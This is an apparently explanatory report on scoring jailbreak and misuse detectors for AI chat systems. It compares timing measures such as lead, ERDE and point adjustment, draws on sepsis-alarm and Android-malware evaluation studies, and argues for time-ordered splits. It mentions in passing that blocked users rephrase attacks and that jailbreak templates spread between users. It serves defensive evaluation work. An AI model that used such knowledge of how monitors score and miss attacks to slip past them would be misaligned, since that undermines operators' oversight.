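Let *c* be the turn at which harm begins, *t* the turn of the first flag and *T* the number of turns in the conversation. The table shows four measures for two ten-turn conversations. The detector first flags both at turn 8, but harm begins at turn 6 in one and turn 10 in the other.

| Measure | Formula | Harm at turn 6 | Harm at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | *t* − *c* | 2 turns | −2 turns |
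| Lead | *c* − *t* | −2 turns | 2 turns |
| Normalised trigger position | *t* / *T* | 80% | 80% |
| Latency cost in ERDE, with *o* = 5 | 1 − 1/(1 + e^(*t* − *o*)) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Delay and lead, which are the same quantity with opposite signs, distinguish the late flag from the timely one. Normalised position and ERDE, an error measure for early-warning systems, give both flags the same value because neither formula includes the time of onset.

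### SafeDream and the average lead

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposed lead as a measure for jailbreak detectors. Its detector converts the internal activations of the model Qwen2.5-7B into a risk score before each reply. It keeps a running sum that rises when the scores stay above their usual level, a method called CUSUM. When the sum is high but inconclusive, the detector simulates eight attacking and eight harmless continuations, three turns ahead, and raises an alarm if the two groups differ enough.

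The SafeDream paper places the onset of harm at the first reply that at least two of three judge models called harmful. SafeDream's average lead over that onset was 1.11 turns on XGuard-Train, the paper's main benchmark, and 1.20 and 1.06 turns on two others. WildGuard, the moderation model that did badly on prefixes in Yu and colleagues' test, had an average lead of −0.53 turns on XGuard-Train, meaning its alarms came after the onset on average.

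Much of WildGuard's deficit arises because Yan and colleagues ran it on the model's replies. Its lead can't exceed zero unless it wrongly flags a harmless reply before the onset. SafeDream acts before the reply, so a lead of zero is enough for it to block the harm. The two numbers therefore don't show how many harmful replies each detector would have stopped.

An average lead can also hide late alarms. One detector might always flag one turn before the harm. Another might flag four turns early in half the conversations and two turns late in the rest. Both have an average lead of one turn, but their recall in time is 100% and 50%, respectively.

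Missed attacks are also a problem because they have no *t*, and therefore no lead. SafeDream's recall on XGuard-Train was 88.7%, so this affects 11.3% of the attacks. If an evaluator leaves them out, a detector can improve its average lead by missing attacks it would have caught late. Recall in time avoids this by counting every miss as a failure.

The result also depends heavily on who decides when harm began. Yan and colleagues repeated the calculation with a looser and a stricter rule:

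| Detector | One judge is enough | Two of three judges | All three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | −3.17 | −0.53 | −0.12 |
| TARS | −2.28 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| SafeDream | −1.53 | 1.11 | 1.54 |

TARS trains a model to resist attacks, and Yan and colleagues treated the model's first refusal as a flag. The detectors come in the same order under every rule for deciding when the harm began, which supports the claim that SafeDream flags earliest. The claim that it warns a turn before the harm is much less secure, because it depends on how many judges must agree that the harm has begun. Requiring one judge instead of two moved the onset about 2.6 turns earlier, in conversations that average about five turns, and the average alarm then came a turn and a half too late.

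SafeDream had an advantage here because Yan and colleagues also trained it on these three judges' labels for separate conversations. A fairer comparison would use judges or human annotators not involved in training to mark the onset.

### How far through the conversation?

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used normalised trigger position. Its monitor converts each exchange into simple facts, such as whether the user asked for instructions and whether the reply contained a procedure. It compares these facts with ten fixed rules, four about a single exchange and six about two consecutive exchanges. Every rule requires substantive content from the model, so a suspicious request alone never triggers a flag. In live use, the monitor would buffer each reply and release it only if no rule matched.

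Each curve shows the share of all harmful conversations that the monitor had flagged by each point, from the first turn to the last. The curve ends at the monitor's recall over full conversations, which was 98.4% on the Chinese version of one benchmark, 96.9% on the English version, and 90.7% on another benchmark, SafeMTData. This is better than averaging over only the detected attacks, because missed attacks lower the curve.

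The monitor flagged more conversations by the midpoint with all ten rules than with only the four single-exchange rules. On SafeMTData, the six extra rules caught 184 more attacks by the end and added five false alarms. They clearly help, but a flag at the midpoint may still come after the harm. A flag's relative position also depends on the length of the recording. A flag at turn 5 of 10 is at 50%, but if the user chats harmlessly for another ten turns, the same flag is at 25%.

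SafeMTData labels complete attack sequences as positive, including those that end with the model refusing. If the model never gave a harmful reply, a flag may correctly detect an attack, but it can't be early or late relative to any harm.

The same limitation applies within a single reply. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG team, describes a detector that reads the protected model's activations while the model writes. Of the harmful replies it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. The first 10% of a 600-token reply is 60 tokens, which is enough for a dangerous instruction. The Sing Team found that most harmful replies in existing safety tests turn harmful almost immediately, so even these early flags could be late.

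The 86.3% also leaves out the replies the detector missed. If recall were 80%, for example, it would correspond to 69% of all harmful replies.

### Why an earlier flag can be worse

Detectors can also increase their lead by flagging conversations prematurely, so lead too should be reported with a false-alarm rate. When Yan and colleagues removed the running sum from SafeDream, its lead rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and its recall from 88.7% to 93.8%. But the share of harmless conversations it flagged also rose, from 7.9% to 13.8%, which means 590 more interruptions per 10,000.

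The longer lead may prevent little extra harm. A detector that acts before the reply blocks the harmful turn even with a lead of zero. Flagging the conversation one turn earlier helps if the preceding replies already contained useful pieces of the harmful information, or if the operator needs time to bring in a human. Otherwise, the detector just has less evidence when it decides.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested directly for premature flags. Human annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 replies where the harm was easy to locate. Two streaming detectors trained on token-level labels, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard and Li and Sheng's SCM-7B, tended to flag replies before the human-marked onset. The NExT-Guard detector needs no such labels because it monitors features inside an existing moderation model that are more active on unsafe text. Its flags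 closely followed the distribution of human-marked onsets.

A detector can match the overall distribution of harm onsets without flagging each reply at the right time. If harm begins 10% of the way through one reply and 60% of the way through another, a detector that flags them at 60% and 10% respectively matches the distribution perfectly, but it flags the first reply far too late and the second too early. Measuring the gap between flag and onset within each reply would reveal these errors.

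Fang and colleagues attribute the premature flags to the detectors having learned to react to alarming words regardless of context. The detectors may instead have correctly predicted, from the question and the opening of the reply, that the rest would be harmful. The 300 replies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An evaluator would also need harmless replies with similar beginnings, like those in SingStreamBench.

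*PGuard* provides some evidence against the keyword explanation, at least for Qwen3Guard. The paper tests several detectors on harmless replies from XSTest and OR-Bench, which measure excessive blocking. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.45% of the replies, SCM-7B 6.24% and NExT-Guard 44.13%. A detector that reacted mainly to alarming words should have done badly on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain many such words.

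*PGuard*, which presents a rival to NExT-Guard, sets NExT-Guard's threshold itself because no official setting was available. A different threshold could reduce the 44.13%, but it would also delay or remove some correct flags. An operator therefore needs NExT-Guard's false-alarm rate at the threshold that produced its good timing before comparing it with the other detectors.

### Putting a price on delay

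Researchers who look for signs of illness in online posts have tried to measure errors and delay with a single score. For *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, Losada and Crestani (2016) collected the Reddit histories of 137 people who reported a diagnosis of depression and 755 others. A system reads each person's posts in order and decides when to raise an alarm. In 2017 Losada, Crestani and Parapar organised the first eRisk, a shared task where research teams tested their systems on this problem.

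Losada and Crestani's measure, the early risk detection error (ERDE), gives each decision a cost:

- A false alarm costs *c*_fp.
- A missed case costs *c*_fn.
- A correct alarm after *k* posts costs *c*_tp × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(*k* − *o*))].
- Correctly leaving someone alone costs nothing.

The final score is the average penalty per person, so lower is better. The parameter *o* sets the number of posts at which the penalty for delay rises fastest. With *o* = 5 and *c*_tp = 1, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.12 after three posts, 0.50 after five and 0.95 after eight. They recommend setting *c*_tp equal to *c*_fn where late detection has severe consequences, so that a very late alarm is penalized as much as a miss.

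They suggest setting *c*_fp to the share of positive cases in the data and fixing *c*_fn at 1, which keeps trivial strategies from scoring best. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are positive, a system that never raises an alarm has a total penalty of 100. A system that flags everyone after the first post has a penalty of about 101, almost all of it from 9,900 false alarms at 0.01 each. These settings count one miss as heavily as 100 false alarms, and an operator of a misuse detector would have to decide whether that ratio is right.

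The larger problem for misuse detection is that ERDE counts *k* from the first post in the record, regardless of when the harm occurs. Some people in the collection had been diagnosed years before, and most of their posts came after the diagnosis, so an alarm on the fifth post was early only relative to the start of the record. In a chat where the harm comes at turn 20, a flag at turn 15 would receive a penalty of nearly 1 with *o* = 5, even though it came before the harm. If the harm came at turn 2, a flag at turn 4 would be too late but would receive a penalty of only 0.27.

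An evaluator can fix this by replacing *o* with each conversation's own onset. If the penalty then jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the harmful reply reaches the user, every late flag counts as a miss, and the average penalty over harmful conversations is 1 minus recall in time. A gradual rise makes more sense when harm accumulates, as in a long set of instructions.

### One hit for a whole attack

Time-series anomaly detection, which looks for faults and attacks in streams such as server measurements, has had a related scoring problem for years. In 2018 Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment, which became standard in the field. Under this rule, if a detector flags any step in an anomalous segment, the evaluator counts every step in the segment as detected.

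Long segments make this rule extremely generous. A detector that flags 1% of steps at random will hit a segment of 300 steps at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In a recording of 30,000 steps with ten attacks of 300 steps each, the random detector would flag about 30 steps during attacks and 270 during normal operation. The table shows its expected results under several scoring rules.

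| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each step separately | 1% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 95% | 91% | 0.93 |
| Point adjustment, only if a flag comes within 30 steps | 26% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Point adjustment, only if the detector flags 20% of the segment | 1% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Count attacks for recall and steps for precision | 95% | 10% | 0.18 |

Precision here is the share of flagged steps that belong to an attack. Point adjustment raises it from 10% to 91% because each lucky hit adds about 300 correct steps, while a false alarm adds one wrong step.

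*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed by proof and experiment that random scores could match the best published methods under point adjustment. The adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85 with no change to the detector.

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K = 20, shown in the table's fourth row, the random detector loses its advantage. But PA%K ignores when the flags occur, so a detector can flag only the last fifth of an attack, after the damage is done, and still get credit for the whole segment. PA%K also suits a blocking detector poorly, because the first flag ends the conversation.

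Other corrections account for delay. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) recommends counting each attack once, whatever its length, and limiting how late the first flag may come. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gradually reduces the credit as the delay grows. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) describes another variant that gives credit only from the first hit onwards, so the time steps before it still count as missed.

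An evaluator can also subtract what chance would have achieved. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a formula for this from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

In the example above, a real detector with a point-adjusted F1 of 0.95 would have an adjusted score of (0.95 − 0.93)/(1 − 0.93), or about 0.29.

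The newer measures also have weaknesses when researchers report only their best attempt. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random detectors on 250 recordings, each with one anomaly. With a single attempt, a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on no more than 11% of the recordings under any measure. With the best of 41 attempts, that share rose to 60% for AUC and 98% for affiliation-F1, but stayed at 8% for the area under the precision-recall curve.

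A recording with one anomaly amounts to a single positive example, so the AUC of random scores varies widely and a few attempts will produce a high one. A benchmark with few harmful conversations has a similar weakness. Lyu recommends that researchers disclose how many attempts they made.

Misuse evaluations can make the same error as point adjustment by counting hits per reply but false alarms per token. If replies are 300 tokens long, a detector that flags 1% of tokens at random would then show 95% recall at a 1% FPR. Counted per reply, its FPR is also 95%, so it cannot distinguish misuse from harmless replies.

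### When one alert is enough

Point adjustment is defensible for a server failure that lasts for hours. An engineer needs one alert to start investigating and can then find the rest of the failure without help, so flagging every step would add nothing.

The same is true of some misuse. Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about people who need correct answers to many questions to make a weapon. In their simplified model, a project fails unless every step succeeds. If a detector flags the first harmful reply too late to block it, and the operator closes the account that day, the user has one of perhaps fifty answers they need. The flag still came before the user could finish the project, although they may open another account and continue.

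This argument justifies counting each attack once, but not crediting a single hit with 300 correct steps. Sørbø and Ruocco recommend a composite F-score when one warning during an anomaly is enough. This score, shown in the last row of the table, counts recall by attack and precision by step. The random detector still finds 95% of the attacks, but its F1 is only 0.18 because nine out of ten alerts are false. An investigator would have to open all 300 alerts to find the 30 that belong to an attack.

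The defence is weakest when a single reply does the damage, such as working intrusion code that the user can run at once. The detector has then failed to stop the attack, though an investigation may still prevent the next one.

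## What did hospital sepsis alarms reveal about scoring repeated warnings?

Hospitals also run alarms that score the same case repeatedly. Researchers have tested one of them at more than 20 US hospitals. Its measured performance ranges from excellent to slightly worse than chance, depending largely on which scores they counted.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a medical-records company, supplies the Epic Sepsis Model to hundreds of hospitals. The model gives each patient a new risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

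Version 1 came out in 2018. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

### The same alarm with an AUC of 0.86 or 0.62

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalisations (3.3%).

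They first gave each hospitalisation a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the 8 hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, recall was 62% and precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

The researchers then evaluated the model hour by hour. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. They calculated an AUC for each hour since admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average AUC was 0.62 and precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

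Both precision figures are correct, but one is per patient and the other is per alert. If a nurse reviews every patient who has ever triggered an alert, about one in seven will turn out to have sepsis. If a doctor responds to each alert as it comes, only one in 25 will be followed by sepsis within eight hours.

### How a known onset time inflates the result

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after admission, and the model's score crosses the threshold at hours 3, 12 and 28. Under the first method, the evaluator looks up the onset time, which nobody knew during the stay, and keeps only the scores from hours 22 to 30. The stay counts as a success because of the alert at hour 28.

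The evaluator has used the onset time to drop the alerts at hours 3 and 12 from the calculation. Either alert would have counted as a false alarm if the patient had never developed sepsis, and by the eight-hour standard both were false alarms here too.

A patient without sepsis has no onset time, so the evaluator takes the highest score from the entire stay. The evaluator therefore measures recall over a window of at most eight hours, but measures the false positive rate over stays of any length. Tuttle and colleagues argue that each figure can be interpreted separately, but that an AUC combining them does not correspond to any decision a clinician has to make.

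The different lengths can even make a useless detector look good. Suppose a detector outputs random numbers, and the evaluator compares the highest of *m* scores from each sick patient with the highest of *n* scores from each healthy one. The top score of all *m* + *n* is equally likely to be any of them, so

AUC = *m* / (*m* + *n*)

If the random detector scores patients once an hour, over an eight-hour window for sick patients and a four-hour stay for healthy ones, its AUC is 8/12, or 0.67. If the healthy patients stay for 48 hours instead, its AUC falls to 8/56, or 0.14.

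At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which gave many of them few chances to trigger a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues list these short stays among the reasons for the high AUC. However, a quarter of those patients stayed more than 30 hours, which would have lowered the AUC.

The second effect can outweigh the first. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive-care stays. When the researchers shortened the stays of patients without sepsis to lengths comparable to the time before onset in patients with sepsis, the AUC based on highest scores rose by 0.08, so the unadjusted comparison had understated the model's performance.

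The Charité team also tested a method that uses one score from a fixed time before onset, such as six hours. This again requires the onset time, and the evaluator must also choose a comparable moment for patients who never develop sepsis. Using the end of their stay makes the task too easy, because patients about to leave are usually stable. On the American data used to develop the model, choosing an earlier, matched moment lowered the AUC by 0.14.

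### How typical is the Tufts result?

Two other studies of version 2 found a much smaller gap between the two ways of scoring. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems where the alerts were live.

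| Hospitals | Model | AUC per stay | AUC per prediction | Prediction covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts | General version | 0.86 | 0.62 | Next 8 hours |
| Mass General Brigham | Trained locally | 0.89 | 0.84 | Next 8 hours |
| Four US systems | Tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | Next 12 hours |

AUC per stay was higher at every site, but the difference was 0.07 or less outside Tufts. Local training may explain some of this, although the general version did almost as well on whole stays.

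The Tufts averaging method, which compares patients only with others at the same hour since admission, probably contributed too. Most sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and the model's scores were also highest early on. Matching this pattern raises a model's AUC if the evaluator pools predictions from all hours, but not if the evaluator computes a separate AUC for each hour. The 0.62 is therefore a poor guide to how much per-stay scoring inflates results in general.

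Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that scoring every prediction has its own weakness, because the result depends on choices such as how far ahead a prediction should reach. Wong and colleagues' data show how much this matters. They chose a threshold at each health system that caught 60% of sepsis cases per stay, then applied it to every prediction:

| Sepsis must begin | Precision | Alerts per correct alert |
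|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| Within 12 hours | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| At any time in the stay | 13–26% | 4–8 |

The model and its alerts are the same in every row. More alerts count as correct when the period is longer, so precision rises. AUC fell from 0.75–0.86 at 4 hours to 0.72–0.83 over the whole stay, because sepsis several days away is harder to predict.

An evaluator should choose the scoring period to suit what staff will do with the alert. The next few hours are the relevant period if staff will give antibiotics immediately, but the rest of the stay may be reasonable if they will only add the patient to a watch list.

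### What happens when staff mute the alarm

Hospitals often let staff silence an alert for some hours, because the score may stay above the threshold for a long time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the average AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

Suppose sepsis begins at hour 12 and the first alert comes at hour 3. That alert is nine hours early, so it counts as false. The alarm then stays silent until hour 11, even if the score remains high from hour 5 to hour 10, when an alert would have counted as correct. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened often, because early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis.

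Muting may do less harm than the 0.53 suggests. If the alert at hour 3 had led a nurse to watch the patient closely, muting the later alerts would have done little harm, but if the nurse had dismissed it, muting would have hidden the alerts that mattered. The model ran silently at Tufts, so we can't tell from the data which was more common. The result also applies only to a threshold of 25 and a muting period of eight hours.

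Muting reduces the number of alarms. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, a four-hour silence cut alarms from 0.55 to 0.14 per hour for Berlin patients without sepsis and from 0.74 to 0.18 for those with it. Both groups lost about three quarters of their alarms, so the remaining ones were no more likely to be correct. Wong and colleagues also found that precision stayed low when they simulated an eight-hour silence.

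### Alarms that came after the doctors

An alarm can also score well by responding to what staff have already done. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. If the model uses these orders from the patient's record as inputs, they raise the patient's risk score and can trigger an alert. If the patient does not meet the formal criteria for sepsis until an hour later, the evaluator counts the alert as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

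The dispute over version 1 began with a disagreement about when sepsis starts. Epic had defined onset as the moment a clinician intervened, and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan used a different definition, counted only scores from before onset, and found an AUC of 0.63, with 33% recall and 12% precision. Karandeep Singh, a member of the Michigan team, said in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides disagreed about the onset and timing of sepsis.

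In a statement to TechTarget, Epic replied that the Michigan team had used a threshold that flagged patients broadly and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. An alarm that finds such patients can be useful even if its AUC is low, but only if staff can handle the false alerts.

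Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether version 1 flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can reveal failing circulation) as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

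| Scores counted | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it doesn't measure early warning. The last row covers the period when staff could have learned something new from an alert. The University of Michigan news release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described the model as possibly "cribbing doctors' suspicions".

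Copying is only part of the explanation. The model also had less information earlier in the stay, with a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, so patients scored over a longer period had more chances to reach a high one. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. This difference could help explain why the AUC fell below 0.5.

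To separate these causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. When they removed predictions made after the first order, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simple model had no access to orders, the 0.06 difference is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model had gained from them.

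In this kind of leakage, the evaluator places the decision too late. The alarm is meant to prompt a doctor to act, so the decision it should inform comes before the doctor has acted. The evaluation still follows the rule on available information, because the doctor's order was already in the record when the model produced its score.

### How much warning did staff get?

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined version 1 of the model at two county-run emergency departments in Houston. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. Recall was 41.5% and precision 31.4% when an alert at any time counted, but recall fell to 14.7% and precision to 7.6% when sepsis had to follow within six hours. The median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset.

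Even the 14.7% is too high. It is calculated from 550 timely alerts and 3,180 patients with sepsis but no alert, and omits 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert came too early or too late. Counting those patients as misses lowers recall in time to 10.1%. The paper's separate timing analysis found 1,126 alerts in the six hours before onset, which would make recall in time 20.7%. The two counts of timely alerts differ, but both give a recall far below 41.5%.

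Hospital staff may also want the warning long before the recorded onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start them 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, a standard definition of sepsis. At Tufts, the median alert came two hours before onset by that definition, so it might have been five hours late for these clinicians. But all eight cases involved sepsis, and clinicians who expected this may have chosen to treat earlier than they would at a bedside.

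### The case for version 2

The newer model did much better than the older one at flagging sepsis before clinicians acted. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off for each sepsis patient back to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body-fluid culture. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across the four health systems. In the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

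This is strong evidence against assuming that version 2 has the same fault as version 1. But the lead times exclude the 40% of cases the model missed at the chosen threshold. Among the cases it caught at Oregon Health & Science University, the median lead time was 3.4 hours, but a quarter had no lead time.

The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A deployed alarm would have no reliable score for them before onset. Counting them as missed would reduce recall from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

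Because the alerts were live, they may also have prompted some of the orders that later helped to define a case as sepsis. Wong and colleagues recognise this risk, but they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to version 2. The hospitals were already using version 1 alerts, so this comparison can't rule out an effect that was present before the switch.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently. For Sepsis-3 cases, they found no drop in AUC when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they used the first lactate order as the cutoff instead, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

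That fall could mean that the model learns from lactate orders, or that the comparison became harder. The area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when the target is more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that sepsis was more common in the remaining group, as it would be if most of the healthiest patients never had a lactate test. The model may therefore have had to pick out sepsis among people who were all fairly ill.

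### From patients to conversations

Unequal lengths affect evaluations of misuse detectors in the same way as evaluations of sepsis alarms. Suppose an evaluator takes the highest score from the three turns before onset in each harmful conversation and from all turns in each harmless one. A detector that scores turns at random would have an AUC of 0.75 if the harmless conversations had one turn each, and 0.25 if they had nine. Comparing conversations at the same turn avoids this bias. It also avoids testing the detector on a harmless user's final "thanks", which is as easy to classify as a patient who is about to go home.

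If a misuse detector sends flags to human reviewers and the operator mutes repeat flags on an account for a day, a false flag in the morning can hide a real attack in the afternoon. If the detector blocks instead, its first flag ends the conversation, whereas a hospital patient keeps getting new scores after an alarm. False alarms from a blocking detector are therefore better counted per conversation, because scoring every later turn would count decisions the detector would never make.

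In misuse detection, the model's own refusal often plays the role of the doctor's order. A detector that reads replies can learn that "I can't help with that" tends to follow harmful requests. It would then have high recall on attacks the model had already stopped, but might do badly on those that succeeded. An evaluator can check for this by adapting Kamran and colleagues' method and counting only scores from before the first refusal, warning or account restriction. A late flag may be even less useful here than in a hospital, because a refusal usually prevents the harm, while a blood culture only starts the search for an infection.

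Onset is easier to locate in a conversation than in sepsis, because the harmful text has a definite position, even if judges disagree about which turn begins the misuse. The Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on cultures and antibiotics, so a patient never counts as a case if nobody suspected an infection. Wong and colleagues' data therefore can't show whether the model would have found patients whom every doctor missed.

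The hospital precision figures don't apply to misuse detectors, because sepsis is much more common than serious misuse is likely to be. Patients also don't try to avoid the alarm, whereas a blocked user can rephrase the request and try again.

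## How much does shuffling the data flatter a detector?

Blocked users often rephrase their requests, and the versions that work spread to other users. A collection of attacks on an AI system therefore tends to contain many variants of a much smaller number of ideas. If an evaluator shuffles the collection before dividing it into training and test sets, variants of the same attack end up in both.

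Suppose a new jailbreak template appears on 1 March, and users send 40 variants of it by the end of June. The evaluator puts a random 80% of the data into the training set and tests on the rest. If the variant from 1 March lands in the test set, the detector will have trained on about 31 later variants that the operator did not have on that date.

A time-ordered split avoids this because all the training and tuning data come before all the test data. It also needs a gap to allow for labels that had not yet arrived when training began.

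### Android apps in date order

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of split on 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malware, which was the paper's estimate of the share among Android apps overall.

They tested two published detectors. DREBIN checks an app for a long list of features, such as the permissions it requests. MaMaDroid models which functions in the app call which others. For the shuffled test, they used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. For the realistic test, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The table shows F1 scores for these two tests and two other arrangements, all with 10% malware.

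| Arrangement | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors recognised past malware better than future malware. If only the distance in time mattered, the two directions should give similar results. Pendlebury and colleagues expected the difference, because a detector that has seen one variant of an old malware family will probably recognise the others. The comparison is rough because each run used training data from a different period.

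When the malware and the harmless apps come from different periods, a detector can learn to recognise an app's age. Malware written before Android introduced a function can't use it, so the detector can treat that function as a sign that an app is harmless. Similarly, a misuse detector trained on harmless chats from 2023 and attacks from 2026 could treat the names of recent AI models as signs of an attack.

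Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints on a fair test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each test period, the harmful and harmless items must come from the same stretch of time.
- The share of harmful items in the test set must be close to the share in real use.

Breaking the last constraint can hide the effect of breaking the others. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets, DREBIN's F1 was 0.98 on shuffled data and 0.94 in date order, and MaMaDroid's was 0.97 and 0.96. The large losses in the table almost disappeared because F1 had little room to fall. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test set. A jailbreak benchmark consisting mostly of attacks could hide a detector's decline in the same way.

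### AUT, a summary of performance over time

A detector that works well in January and badly in December can have a respectable average for the year. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore divide the test data into periods, usually months, and calculate a score for each. They summarise the resulting curve by the area under it, called area under time (AUT):

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ₊₁) + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

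Here *f* is a performance measure such as F1, *x*ₖ is the *k*th test period and *N* is the number of periods. A perfect detector has an AUT of 1.

Suppose a detector's F1 over five months is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.70. A detector with an F1 of 0.7 every month has the same AUT, but an operator who retrains every two months would prefer the first detector because its F1 is higher in the first two months. The AUT alone doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator should publish the monthly curve with it.

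Over the 24 test months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. DREBIN and the neural network had performed about equally well on shuffled data. When the data was kept in date order, DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, but the neural network did better over the full two years. Anyone relying on the best scores in the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, whose reported F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

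In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that performance could fall by up to 50% in a realistic test. They also studied malicious Windows programs and PDF files and found less drift. The size of the loss therefore depends on how fast each kind of attack changes, so the Android figures can't be assumed to apply to misuse of AI systems.

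### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same decline in jailbreak detection. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B as a detector on the first month of data, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at an FPR of 0.1%.

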